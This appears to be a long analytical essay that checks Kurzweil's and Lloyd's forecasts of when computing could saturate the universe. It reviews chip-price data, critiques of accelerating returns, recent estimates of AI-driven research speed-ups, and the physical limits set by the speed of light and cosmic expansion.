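These calculations also leave out growth in the number of chips, which Kurzweil put at 8.3 percent a year in 2005. If the computing done by each chip doubled every two years, total computing would double about every twenty months, and 264 doublings would take about 430 years. So the 600-year estimate is too long even on its own assumptions, unless the number of computers stops growing.

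### Kurzweil's 300 years

In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil said that humanity was multiplying its computing capacity by at least a thousand every decade, which is one doubling a year. At this rate, capacity grows by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in 300 years, and he compared this with Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold 10⁹⁰ bits. However, the first number is a growth factor and the second is an amount of memory, so they would be comparable only if all the computers of 2002 had held one bit in total.

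Lloyd estimated that all computers in 2001 had no more than 10²¹ bits of memory. Growing from there to 10⁹⁰ bits, a factor of 10⁶⁹, would take 230 years at Kurzweil's rate. Reaching the number of operations per second that the universe's matter could perform would take 265 years at the same rate. Kurzweil's 300 years is therefore too long by his own assumptions. He did call it conservative, but because he expected growth to speed up.

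His date for the solar system can be checked in the same way. If a calculation and an operation are treated as the same, a thousandfold increase per decade from 10²³ in 2001 reaches his range of 10⁷⁰ to 10⁸⁰ calculations per second between 2158 and 2191. This agrees with his forecast that the solar system will be nearly saturated within 200 years.

### Why the date moved forward in 2005

Kurzweil believes that the doubling time is shrinking. In the 2002 talk he said that computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one year by the end. He left this acceleration out of his 300-year calculation but included it in the 2005 book, which is why his forecast for the universe became earlier by a century or more.

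In the book, Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a thousand dollars could buy rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁸ calculations per second during the twentieth century, a factor of 10¹³. He projects that it will reach 10⁶⁰ by 2100, a further factor of 10⁵², which implies an average doubling time of about seven months in the twenty-first century.

His date of 2045 for the singularity depends on the same acceleration. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the research group AI Impacts, reports that he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. The rise from 10⁸ to 10¹⁷ would thus have taken about three decades, and a further rise by the same factor would take little more than one.

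Kurzweil assumes that people will be spending a trillion dollars on computing in 2100, which gives a total of 10⁶⁹ calculations per second. He doesn't show the steps from there to saturating the universe, but they are easy to reconstruct. If the doubling time stayed at seven months, computing would reach 10⁹⁰ calculations per second in about 2140 and 10¹²⁰, a figure he takes from the holographic principle, in about 2198. These years match his claims that saturation would come "well before the end of the twenty-second century" with the lower figure and by the end of that century with the higher one. If the doubling time kept shrinking, both dates would be earlier.

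The projection looks much stranger when expressed as an amount of matter. Kurzweil estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without becoming extremely hot. At that density, 10⁶⁹ calculations per second would take 10²⁷ kilograms of computer, about half the mass of Jupiter, which he calculates would cost a trillion dollars. The projection is based on a trend in prices, and the price data include no evidence that anyone could move that much matter.

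The last part of the growth is also why the speed of light matters so much to his dates. Once computers are as dense as physics allows, total computing can double only if the amount of matter in them doubles. The observable universe contains roughly 10²¹ times as much matter as the solar system, which is about seventy doublings. At one doubling a year, a civilisation that had just used all the matter in the solar system for computing would have to use all the matter in the observable universe seventy years later.

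Kurzweil accepts that if light speed is an absolute barrier and there are no shortcuts, saturation will take billions of years and exponential growth will "hit a wall" in the twenty-second century. He would bet on someone finding a way around the barrier within a couple of hundred years, but he calls this speculation. His dates for the universe therefore depend on a guess about undiscovered physics as well as on a growth curve.

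### Bits and calculations in the figure of 10⁹⁰

Kurzweil correctly gave Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ as a number of bits in his 2002 talk, but in his 2005 book he mistakenly gave it as a number of calculations per second, still crediting it to Lloyd.

The book correctly describes Lloyd's method as dividing the total energy of the universe by Planck's constant. But that calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁰² operations per second, three trillion times Kurzweil's figure. The mistake also affects his total for cosmic history, which is 10¹⁰⁷ calculations, compared with Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations.

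The book's *Epilogue* repeats the figure of 10⁹⁰ calculations per second and adds that holographic theories might raise it to 10¹²⁰. In Lloyd's work, the holographic figure also counts bits. The *Epilogue* also says the whole civilisation of 2099 has 10⁶⁰ calculations per second, but earlier in the book a thousand dollars buys that much and the total is a billion times higher.

None of this changes the dates much. Correcting 10⁹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰² adds about 42 doublings, which take 24 years at the book's average rate for this century. The reconstructed date moves from about 2140 to 2164, still before the end of the twenty-second century. Even at two years per doubling, the correction adds only 83 years. The billionfold difference over 2099 amounts to about 17 years at the book's rate. These errors have little effect on Kurzweil's forecast because almost any ceiling would have given a similar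 date, so we can learn very little about the universe from that date.

### Starting from 2026

Lloyd's starting level dates from 2001. If total computing has doubled every two years since then, it stands at about 6 × 10²⁶ operations per second in 2026. Reaching the universe's 3 × 10¹⁰² would take another 503 years, which gives the same end date as before, 2529.

If computing has instead doubled every year, the world's total is now about 3 × 10³⁰ operations per second. If it now returns to doubling every two years, the remaining growth would take 478 years and end in 2504. The two assumptions give present totals that differ by a factor of more than 5,000, but end dates that differ by only 25 years. A precise count of the world's computers would therefore do little to improve the forecast.

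The comparison also applies to the overestimate that Lloyd built into his figure for 2001. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second and all machines millions of times fewer, or at most about 10²⁰. That is a thousand times lower than Lloyd's figure, partly because a calculation can involve many elementary operations. Starting from the lower number adds ten doublings, which take twenty years at Lloyd's rate.

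### Ceilings that come first

As computing grows steadily, it reaches lower limits before higher ones. Computers would need more energy than the Sun supplies long before they used all the matter in the universe.

The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. At 3 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit erased, so the Sun's output could power at most 1.4 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second. If each operation erased one bit, computing could double only 87 times from its 2001 level before using the Sun's entire output. That would happen in about 2175 with two-year doublings and in 2088 with one-year doublings.

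The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings, again starting from 10²³ operations per second in 2001. The first three rows assume that every operation erases one bit. The other rows assume that computers rarely erase bits, so matter is the limit.

| Ceiling | Operations per second | Doublings | Years at 2 years each | Years at 1 year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth, at room temperature | 6 × 10³⁷ | 49 | 98 | 49 |
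| The Sun's whole output, at 3 kelvin | 1.4 × 10⁴⁹ | 87 | 174 | 87 |
| The output of the whole galaxy, at 3 kelvin | 1.4 × 10⁶⁰ | 123 | 247 | 123 |
| Solar system without the Sun, hydrogen or helium, as ordinary matter | 10⁶⁶ | 143 | 286 | 143 |
| Whole solar system, turned into radiation | 10⁸¹ | 193 | 385 | 193 |
| Observable universe | 3 × 10¹⁰² | 264 | 528 | 264 |

If computing power doubles every year and computers still use ordinary, irreversible logic, computers on Earth would need all the planet's sunlight by about 2050. Computers in space could use the Sun's whole output, but that allows only 38 more doublings. Adding the other stars in the galaxy, whose total output Kurzweil puts at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, allows another 37.

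The figure for the Sun is generous, because a computer at 3 kelvin is barely warmer than empty space and gives off heat very slowly. To radiate the Sun's whole output at that temperature, it would need the surface area of a sphere about half a light-year in radius. Sandberg's Uranos, the swarm of computers at the Earth's distance from the Sun, is warmer and can erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second. Growth in computing would reach that limit after 76 doublings, or about 150 years after 2001 if each doubling takes two years.

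Reversible logic would, in principle, avoid the energy ceilings. But engineers would have to adopt it and make it almost error-free within the first century or two of a growth curve that is supposed to run for three to six centuries. Kurzweil expects civilisation to use energy on the scale of the Sun's output by the twenty-second century, which fits the one-year column. On his schedule, the switch to reversible computing therefore has to come within this century.

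### How a limit on growth became a date for a simulation

Some popular accounts interpret Lloyd's 600 years differently. According to an online profile, *Seth Lloyd*, he claims that we could "have the whole universe simulated in a computer in 600 years" if computing power keeps following Moore's law, but thinks the law is very unlikely to hold indefinitely.

The parts of this claim can be traced to 2002. Lloyd published his totals for the universe in *Physical Review Letters* that May. He interpreted them as both an upper limit on computing and the minimum a simulation would need, but gave no date for reaching them. In September, Kathy Svitil (2002) presented the totals to a wider audience in *Number Crunching the Cosmos*, a short *Discover* article, mainly as the requirements for a simulation. She compared them with the 10³¹ operations that human-made computers had performed and noted that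 the simulating computer would have to be as powerful as the universe itself, but she also gave no date.

The figure of 600 years appeared in October, in the talk published by Edge. Lloyd gave it as the time by which Moore's law must end. Several paragraphs later, he explained that the same totals are a lower limit on the size of a computer that could simulate the universe exactly. The talk is the most likely source of the sentence in the profile, which combines these two ideas, although Lloyd does not combine them in the talk.

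Lloyd's 600 years is an upper limit on how long growth can last, while his totals are a lower limit on what a simulation needs, so combining them changes their meaning. If growth stopped sooner, as he expected, computers would never be powerful enough for an exact simulation, and even the full 600 years of growth would give them only the minimum power needed.

The simulation would also not be finished by that date. A computer that matched the universe's full capacity in 2529 could begin to replay cosmic history then. At 3 × 10¹⁰² operations per second, it would take about thirteen billion years to perform the 10¹²⁰ operations in that history, as long as the original took.

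The date when a simulation becomes possible depends on how much computing power it needs, and a partial simulation can need much less than a full one. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on gwern.net, sets the requirement at 350 billion times the power of Roadrunner, an IBM supercomputer from 2008. Reaching that level from a single Roadrunner would take 38 doublings, or 57 years at eighteen months per doubling. The essay calls it dubious to assume that Moore's law will hold for that long, but its calculation requires the trend to continue for decades rather than centuries.

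## Whether exponential growth can be assumed to continue

Every projected date for universe-scale computing assumes that computing power will keep doubling for centuries. Lloyd doubted that it would, and Krauss and Starkman assumed it only to work out when it must stop. Kurzweil offers a general reason, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, to expect growth to continue and even speed up.

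### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) writes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a single technology, such as the vacuum tube or the integrated circuit, follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all as it nears its natural limits. He accepts that Moore's law is an S-curve, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology stalls, engineers turn to another, and growth continues.

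Replacement alone would explain steady growth. To explain why growth speeds up, Kurzweil also points to feedback, in which engineers use existing computers to design better ones and people spend more on computing as its value for money improves. Critics compare such trends to the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology develops through its own improving tools and human ingenuity, which he considers relatively unbounded. He agrees that matter and energy set a limit, but expected it to become an issue only "within a couple of centuries".

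He also puts the argument into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount that people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use:

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV.

If spending is constant, W grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows as e^(rt), the solution is

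W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/r)(e^(rt) − 1)],

an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The solution printed in his essay has an exponent that grows only as the square of time, which is a slip, but the curve he fits to the data has the right form. In year Y, $1,000 buys

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

calculations per second. The table gives some values, with the doubling time that the curve implies at each date.

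| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The projection of 10⁶⁰ for 2100 in Kurzweil's 2005 book is close to this. Both versions require the doubling time to keep shrinking, which is much more than a continuation of past growth.

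### The projection and the record

Kurzweil based the curve on 49 famous calculators and computers. Famous machines are not a random sample, since some became famous because they were unusually good for their time. For the years from 2000 onward, he also switched to counting the simple calculations in a neural network, which he expected special circuits to perform at least a hundred times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this factor was equivalent to about six years of progress.

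Companies now sell such circuits as chips for artificial intelligence, so Kurzweil's curve can be compared with real prices. The research group Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Kurzweil's curve gives 10¹⁷ for that date, roughly six hundred times as many. Allowing for inflation since 2001 would nearly halve the gap, but including the rest of the computer, which Epoch AI's prices leave out, would widen it again.

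Kurzweil never defined a "calculation" precisely enough to determine the size of this gap. The growth rate is a better test because it doesn't depend on the unit. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years), while the curve requires it to double every eleven months.

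Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year, a rate close to Kurzweil's, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives almost the same rate as the three-year average. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

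Kurzweil's latest estimate, sixteen months, is also longer than the curve requires. An average over many decades could hide a recent speed-up, so this doesn't prove that growth has slowed. Still, neither his figure nor Epoch AI's supports the claim that the doubling time is shrinking.

The difference soon becomes large. Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. At Epoch AI's rate, that would happen in about 2037. AI Impacts quotes his 2005 book as forecasting 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s and 10²⁶ for the mid-2040s. At Epoch AI's rate, those levels would arrive in about 2041 and 2092, and 10⁶⁰ in about 2284. Reaching 10⁶⁰ by 2100 would require a doubling every six months from now on.

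His prediction for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected them to match a human brain by 2010, and the first machines with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second appeared in 2012. Supercomputer builders can compensate for slow progress in chips by buying more chips, which someone with $1,000 can't do.

### Cheaper chips and more spending

Total computing has grown much faster than performance per dollar. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown, which may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the installed total has grown by about 3.3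 times a year since 2022.

These rates exceed the thousandfold growth per decade that Kurzweil assumed in 2002, since 2.5-fold growth a year compounds to nearly ten-thousandfold growth in a decade. But they cover only AI chips, and a young market can grow faster than computing as a whole.

Most of this growth came from spending. Epoch AI's sales figures rose sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, these give a fortyfold increase, or a little more than five doublings, four of which came from spending. Spending also accounted for most of the growth in the performance of the largest AI supercomputers, which doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every thirteen, as Epoch AI reported in an earlier newsletter.

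Spending on computing can't grow faster than the economy for long. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations later that year. Investment in AI is already near $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that building computers even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

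If the computing power a dollar buys rises by 49 percent a year and the total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips has to rise by about 68 percent a year. At that rate, annual chip sales would grow from $240 billion to roughly $115 trillion, the present output of the whole world economy, in about twelve years. Spending growth would have to slow by then, and computing could afterwards grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and the economy expanded. Kurzweil could answer that machine intelligence will make the economy itself grow much faster, but that is a further forecast that can't be based on the chip data.

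### S-curves without a known ceiling

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book for a journal and found it unscientific. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that nature contains no lasting exponentials, only the beginnings of S-curves. In the simplest kind of natural growth, the rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. This leads to the logistic curve,

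X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Rabbits in a fenced field follow it, and so do epidemics and sales of a new product.

Kurzweil answers that new S-curves keep replacing old ones. Modis replies that such a series lies inside a larger S-curve, which eventually levels off too. Kurzweil also expects a final limit, but one so far beyond the singularity that it doesn't affect his forecast. The two disagree about how high that limit is.

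Smooth exponential data are equally compatible with a ceiling just ahead and one centuries away, because a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential at first. If E is the value of the exponential and M is the ceiling of the logistic curve, the exponential exceeds the curve by a fraction E/M. Modis considers a difference of 15 percent large enough to notice. By then the logistic curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and has fewer than three doublings left, which would give about five years' warning at the present rate for AI chips. If the ceiling is a billion times higher than today's level, the two curves now differ by one part in a billion.

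To estimate where the ceiling is, Modis therefore needs another premise. He argues that no growth process seriously affects society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a small seedling can still be eaten by rabbits. From the histories of American oil production, Moore's law and world population, he concludes that a trend can grow by a factor of at most about 14 after it starts to matter. Computing is a clear counterexample, because banks, armies and laboratories already relied on computers by 1970, and computers have since become many millions of times more powerful.

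Modis's forecasts have also been too low, which favours Kurzweil. In 2012, he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. The newest Intel chip on his graph had about three billion, so his forecast implied a ceiling near 25 billion. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. Modis counted only Intel's processors, so the comparison is not exact, but his forecast was still far too low. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for some time at a third of the population, but more than half of the people there are now online.

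Modis is more convincing about Kurzweil's statistics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he complains that Kurzweil doesn't check his data carefully or estimate their uncertainty. Kurzweil judged his curves by their correlation with the data, but a high correlation doesn't show that a curve has the right shape. When Modis applied a stricter measure of fit to data on the American economy, a logistic curve fitted about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential.

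Kurzweil and Modis both use lists of historical milestones. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that an exponential trend would have produced milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His own logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But his test depends as much as Kurzweil's graphs do on someone's judgement of what counts as a milestone. For example, the spread of deep learning in the 2010s could be counted as a milestone or only as a step towards one.

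### Research that gets harder

Thorstad disputes the idea that machines will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate. This differs from growth in operations per second, but Kurzweil relies on such self-improvement because he expects smarter machines to keep shortening the doubling time. Thorstad argues that this growth would be extraordinary and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence to show that it is likely. He does not argue that it is physically impossible.

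One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that exponential growth will continue is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. For chips, Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into each doubling.

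Kurzweil's equations already include the rise in research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, so this rise weakens his case less than it seems to. In his model, each doubling of knowledge takes twice as much computing as the one before. At that rate, effort would have had to rise about two-million-fold over the 21 or so doublings of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but Bloom and colleagues found that it rose eighteenfold. If computers can do the research, growth in computing could easily supply the extra effort.

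How much machines can speed up progress depends on whether they can do all of the work. Thorstad takes a point about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than people do. They would make a millennium of progress in a year only if their experiments, mines, power stations and chip factories also ran a thousand times faster.

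Suppose we change Kurzweil's model slightly, so that more computing speeds up research less than proportionally and dW/dt = cNW^φ with φ below 1. While spending N grows as e^(rt), knowledge W eventually grows as e^(rt/(1 − φ)), an ordinary exponential whose doubling time no longer shrinks. If spending levels off, growth slows further, to a power of time. With φ = ½, for example, computing per dollar would grow only as the square of the number of years.

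Kurzweil's double exponential requires φ to be exactly 1. If φ is greater than 1, the model gives an infinite result at a finite date. Thorstad mentions a famous earlier model of such hyperbolic growth. In a 1960 paper, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. The curve matched past data well, but birth rates later fell, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

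There is now some direct evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

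The estimated speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Even so, AI is already helping people build better AI, as Kurzweil predicted, and the difficulty of finding new ideas has not yet cancelled the gain. This is consistent with Thorstad's argument, which is about improvement by many powers of ten. He allows that diminishing returns may do little harm to research that goes only a few steps beyond present knowledge. In addition, METR's study measured what AI models can do, which better software can improve even if a dollar buys no more operations.

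Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. The strength of this evidence depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in odds. In any case, the argument doesn't directly affect saturation, since a civilisation could fill space with computers no cleverer than today's.

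### From decades to centuries

Most of the evidence for the law of accelerating returns is what Thorstad calls local, meaning it describes growth at one part of the curve. He makes this point in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person and designed a computer. Even if Chalmers is right about Turing, the example describes the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The findings from METR and Epoch AI are also local.

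The record of computing is longer, but it still covers far fewer doublings than the forecasts require. Computing per dollar doubled about 64 times from 1900 to 2025, according to figures from Kurzweil and Epoch AI. The universe-scale forecasts require roughly 240 to 250 more doublings of total computing.

If we know only that the growth has lasted 125 years, and have no reason to think we live near its beginning or its end, we can treat the present as a random moment in its lifetime. The chance that it will last at least t more years is then 125/(125 + t), which is five in six for another 25 years and one in five for another 500.

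We know more than that, and it lowers the odds that growth will continue for the longer period. An AI processor that weighs about a kilogram performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 10⁴⁰, which is 80 doublings away. If performance per kilogram improves as fast as performance per dollar does now, computers will reach Lloyd's figure around 2160.

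Kurzweil's faster curve would reach the limit sooner. Under his 2001 formula, $1,000 would buy 10⁴² calculations per second in 2078, and he gives that speed as the limit for a kilogram of matter. The trend in prices could continue long after that only if matter itself got cheaper.

Kurzweil himself expects exponential growth to end in the twenty-second century unless someone finds a way around the speed of light. His law of accelerating returns describes how one design of computer replaces another, and no better design is possible once matter computes as densely as physics allows. After that, computing can grow only as fast as a civilisation can reach more matter.

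## The speed of light and the expansion of space

A civilisation that had turned its whole solar system into computronium would need matter from other stars for every further doubling. Nothing it sends out can travel faster than light, so after t years it can only have reached matter within a sphere of radius ct.

### Growth with the cube of time

The volume of that sphere is (4/3)π(ct)³. If matter fills space evenly, computing can grow no faster than the cube of time. At that rate, each doubling takes about 26 percent of the time already passed, so a doubling that starts after 100 years takes 26 years, and one that starts after a million years takes 260,000. The growth rate is 3/t per year, which drops below the rate of yearly doubling after a little more than four years.

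The table compares the two kinds of growth from the moment the solar system is full. It assumes one star per 250 cubic light-years, roughly the density near the Sun.

| Years since the solar system was full | Solar systems needed for yearly doubling | Stars that light has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 20 | 1 million | 130 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2,100 |
| 75 | 4 × 10²², about all the matter in the observable universe | 7,100 |
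| 100 | 10³⁰ | 17,000 |

With Lloyd's much lower estimate of the universe's mass, growth would use up all its matter after 70 years instead of 75. With the original estimate and a doubling time of two years, growth would require all the matter in the observable universe after 150 years instead of 75. By then, light would have reached about 57,000 stars.

For long stretches, growth is slower than even the cube of time. The Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light-years thick, so once the sphere is wider than that, the number of stars inside it grows with the square of time. Beyond the edge of the galaxy there is little to collect before the next large galaxy, Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Growth follows the cube of time again only over hundreds of millions of light-years, where galaxies are spread more evenly.

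### Kurzweil's ways around the speed of light

Kurzweil's dates for filling the universe require a way around the speed-of-light limit. He discusses entanglement, which he rejects, as well as a changeable speed of light and wormholes.

Measurements of two entangled particles match, however far apart the particles are. Kurzweil describes an experiment in which Nicolas Gisin of the University of Geneva sent pairs of entangled photons to glass plates seven miles apart. Each photon could pass through its plate or bounce off, and both photons in a pair always did the same. But neither experimenter can choose what a photon does. At each plate the results look like coin tosses, and quantum mechanics implies that the odds at one plate stay the same whatever anyone does at the other. The experimenters can see the match only by comparing their results, which they have to send by ordinary means. Kurzweil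 accepts that the link carries only randomness, so two people can use it to share an encryption key but not to send a message.

Kurzweil takes a change in the speed of light more seriously. Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson of Los Alamos National Laboratory studied isotopes from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in West Africa two billion years ago. They concluded that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, had since fallen by 4.5 parts in 10⁸. This constant depends partly on the speed of light, so Kurzweil reads the result as a hint that light has sped up. If conditions in the universe caused the change, he argues, future engineers might learn to amplify it.

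Later work has not supported the claim. Lamoreaux co-authored a 2006 reanalysis of the reactor that found no change within its margin of error. Atomic clocks now limit any present drift in the constant to about one part in 10¹⁸ a year, about a twentieth of the average rate originally claimed. Even if the claim were correct, a signal crossing the 100,000 light-years of the galaxy would have arrived only about a day and a half earlier.

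Wormholes would help much more if they existed. Kurzweil relies on a 1988 proposal by the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever to enlarge a microscopic wormhole, keep one mouth on Earth and carry the other away by rocket. At 99.995 percent of the speed of light, the trip to the star Vega takes 25 years by Earth's clocks but only three months by the rocket's. Clocks at the two mouths stay synchronized when compared through the tunnel, so someone on Earth could step through to Vega after three months.

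This scheme could restore exponential growth because, by its own clock, a steadily accelerating rocket covers distances that grow exponentially. If space were not expanding, a rocket accelerating at the strength of Earth's gravity would cover about 15,000 light-years in ten years of its own time and 450 million in twenty. People at home could use the matter it reached on the same schedule.

The main difficulty is keeping the wormhole open. Light rays that enter it draw together as it narrows and must spread apart on the other side, but the gravity of ordinary matter only draws light rays together. To make them spread, the wormhole needs matter whose energy, added up along the path of a light ray, is negative. Weinbaum (2026) notes in *Obstructions to Traversable Wormholes in Einstein-Dirac Theory* that every traversable wormhole needs such matter and that most known kinds of matter can't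 meet this requirement.

Weinbaum tested a promising exception, the Dirac field, which describes particles such as electrons and can have negative energy of the right kind. Working inward from one end, he found solutions with a proper mouth and throat, but none that opened out again at the other end. The symmetry that let a field form the throat from one side was wrong for forming it from the other. This is strong numerical evidence, not a proof, and covers only unchanging, spherical wormholes.

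Quantum theory allows another kind of wormhole, but it couldn't speed up the growth of a civilisation, because going through always takes longer, as measured from outside, than light takes to go around. In *Humanly traversable wormholes*, Maldacena and Milekhin (2020) join two magnetically charged black holes by a tunnel and hold it open with the negative energy that quantum fields can have in a confined space. To make the tunnel big enough for people, they assume a kind of matter that nobody has observed. A traveller could cross the galaxy in less than a second by her own clock, but tens of thousands of years would pass outside.

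Kurzweil responds to such obstacles by arguing that future intelligence will be trillions of times greater than ours. "If there are ways, they'll be found," he said in the 2002 talk. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that there are any ways. Greater intelligence helps people find what the laws of nature allow, but understanding those laws better can also strengthen the case that something is impossible, as thermodynamics did for perpetual motion. In Kurzweil's favour, physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity, so they can't rule out every shortcut.

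If civilisations usually get past the speed of light within a few centuries, one that arose anywhere in the universe, even too far away for its light to have reached us, could already be here. Kurzweil concludes that humanity is probably the first. This is awkward for his view, because the more effective he expects the shortcuts to be, the larger the region in which we must have come first.

### How much matter stays within reach

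The expansion of space sets a further limit, because it carries distant galaxies away faster than a probe can follow. Krauss and Starkman calculated how this limits computing, assuming that a constant dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration, already dominates the expansion completely. Distances between galaxies then grow in proportion to e^(Ht), where t is time and H is the expansion rate, about 70 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light-years.

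Imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. As real distances stretch, light covers less and less of the map each year. After a time t, it has covered a map distance of

(c/H)(1 − e^(−Ht)).

Nothing sent from Earth now can ever reach a galaxy beyond the event horizon. The distance to this horizon is roughly c/H, the speed of light divided by the Hubble constant, or about 14 billion light-years. The volume filled by a civilisation expanding at light speed therefore grows at first as the cube of time, then levels off over tens of billions of years. A more exact calculation, which includes the matter in the universe today, puts the horizon a little further out, but it still encloses less than 5 percent of the volume of the observable universe, and a civilisation starting from Earth could never fill the rest without a shortcut through space.

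Slower probes reach much less. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates how much mass a civilisation could reach at different speeds.

| Speed of probes | Furthest distance, in billions of light-years | All matter (kg) | Stars only (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 6 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
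| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 2 × 10⁵² | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |

Most of the mass in the third column is dark matter, which nobody knows how to build with.

These figures are for one-way journeys. Krauss and Starkman asked how much energy a civilisation could bring home. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines spreading out at almost the speed of light, turning the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it back. One suggested method is squeezing the matter into tiny black holes, which would evaporate almost at once. The journeys out and back must together fit within the horizon distance, so the machines can usefully go only halfway, which limits them to one-eighth of the volume.

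The radiation also loses energy as space stretches it on the way home. If the matter lies at a fraction x of the horizon distance, the share of its energy that arrives is

(1 − 2x)/(1 − x).

Two-thirds of the energy gets back from a quarter of the way to the horizon, and none gets back from halfway. Krauss and Starkman put the average loss at another factor of eight, so the civilisation collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

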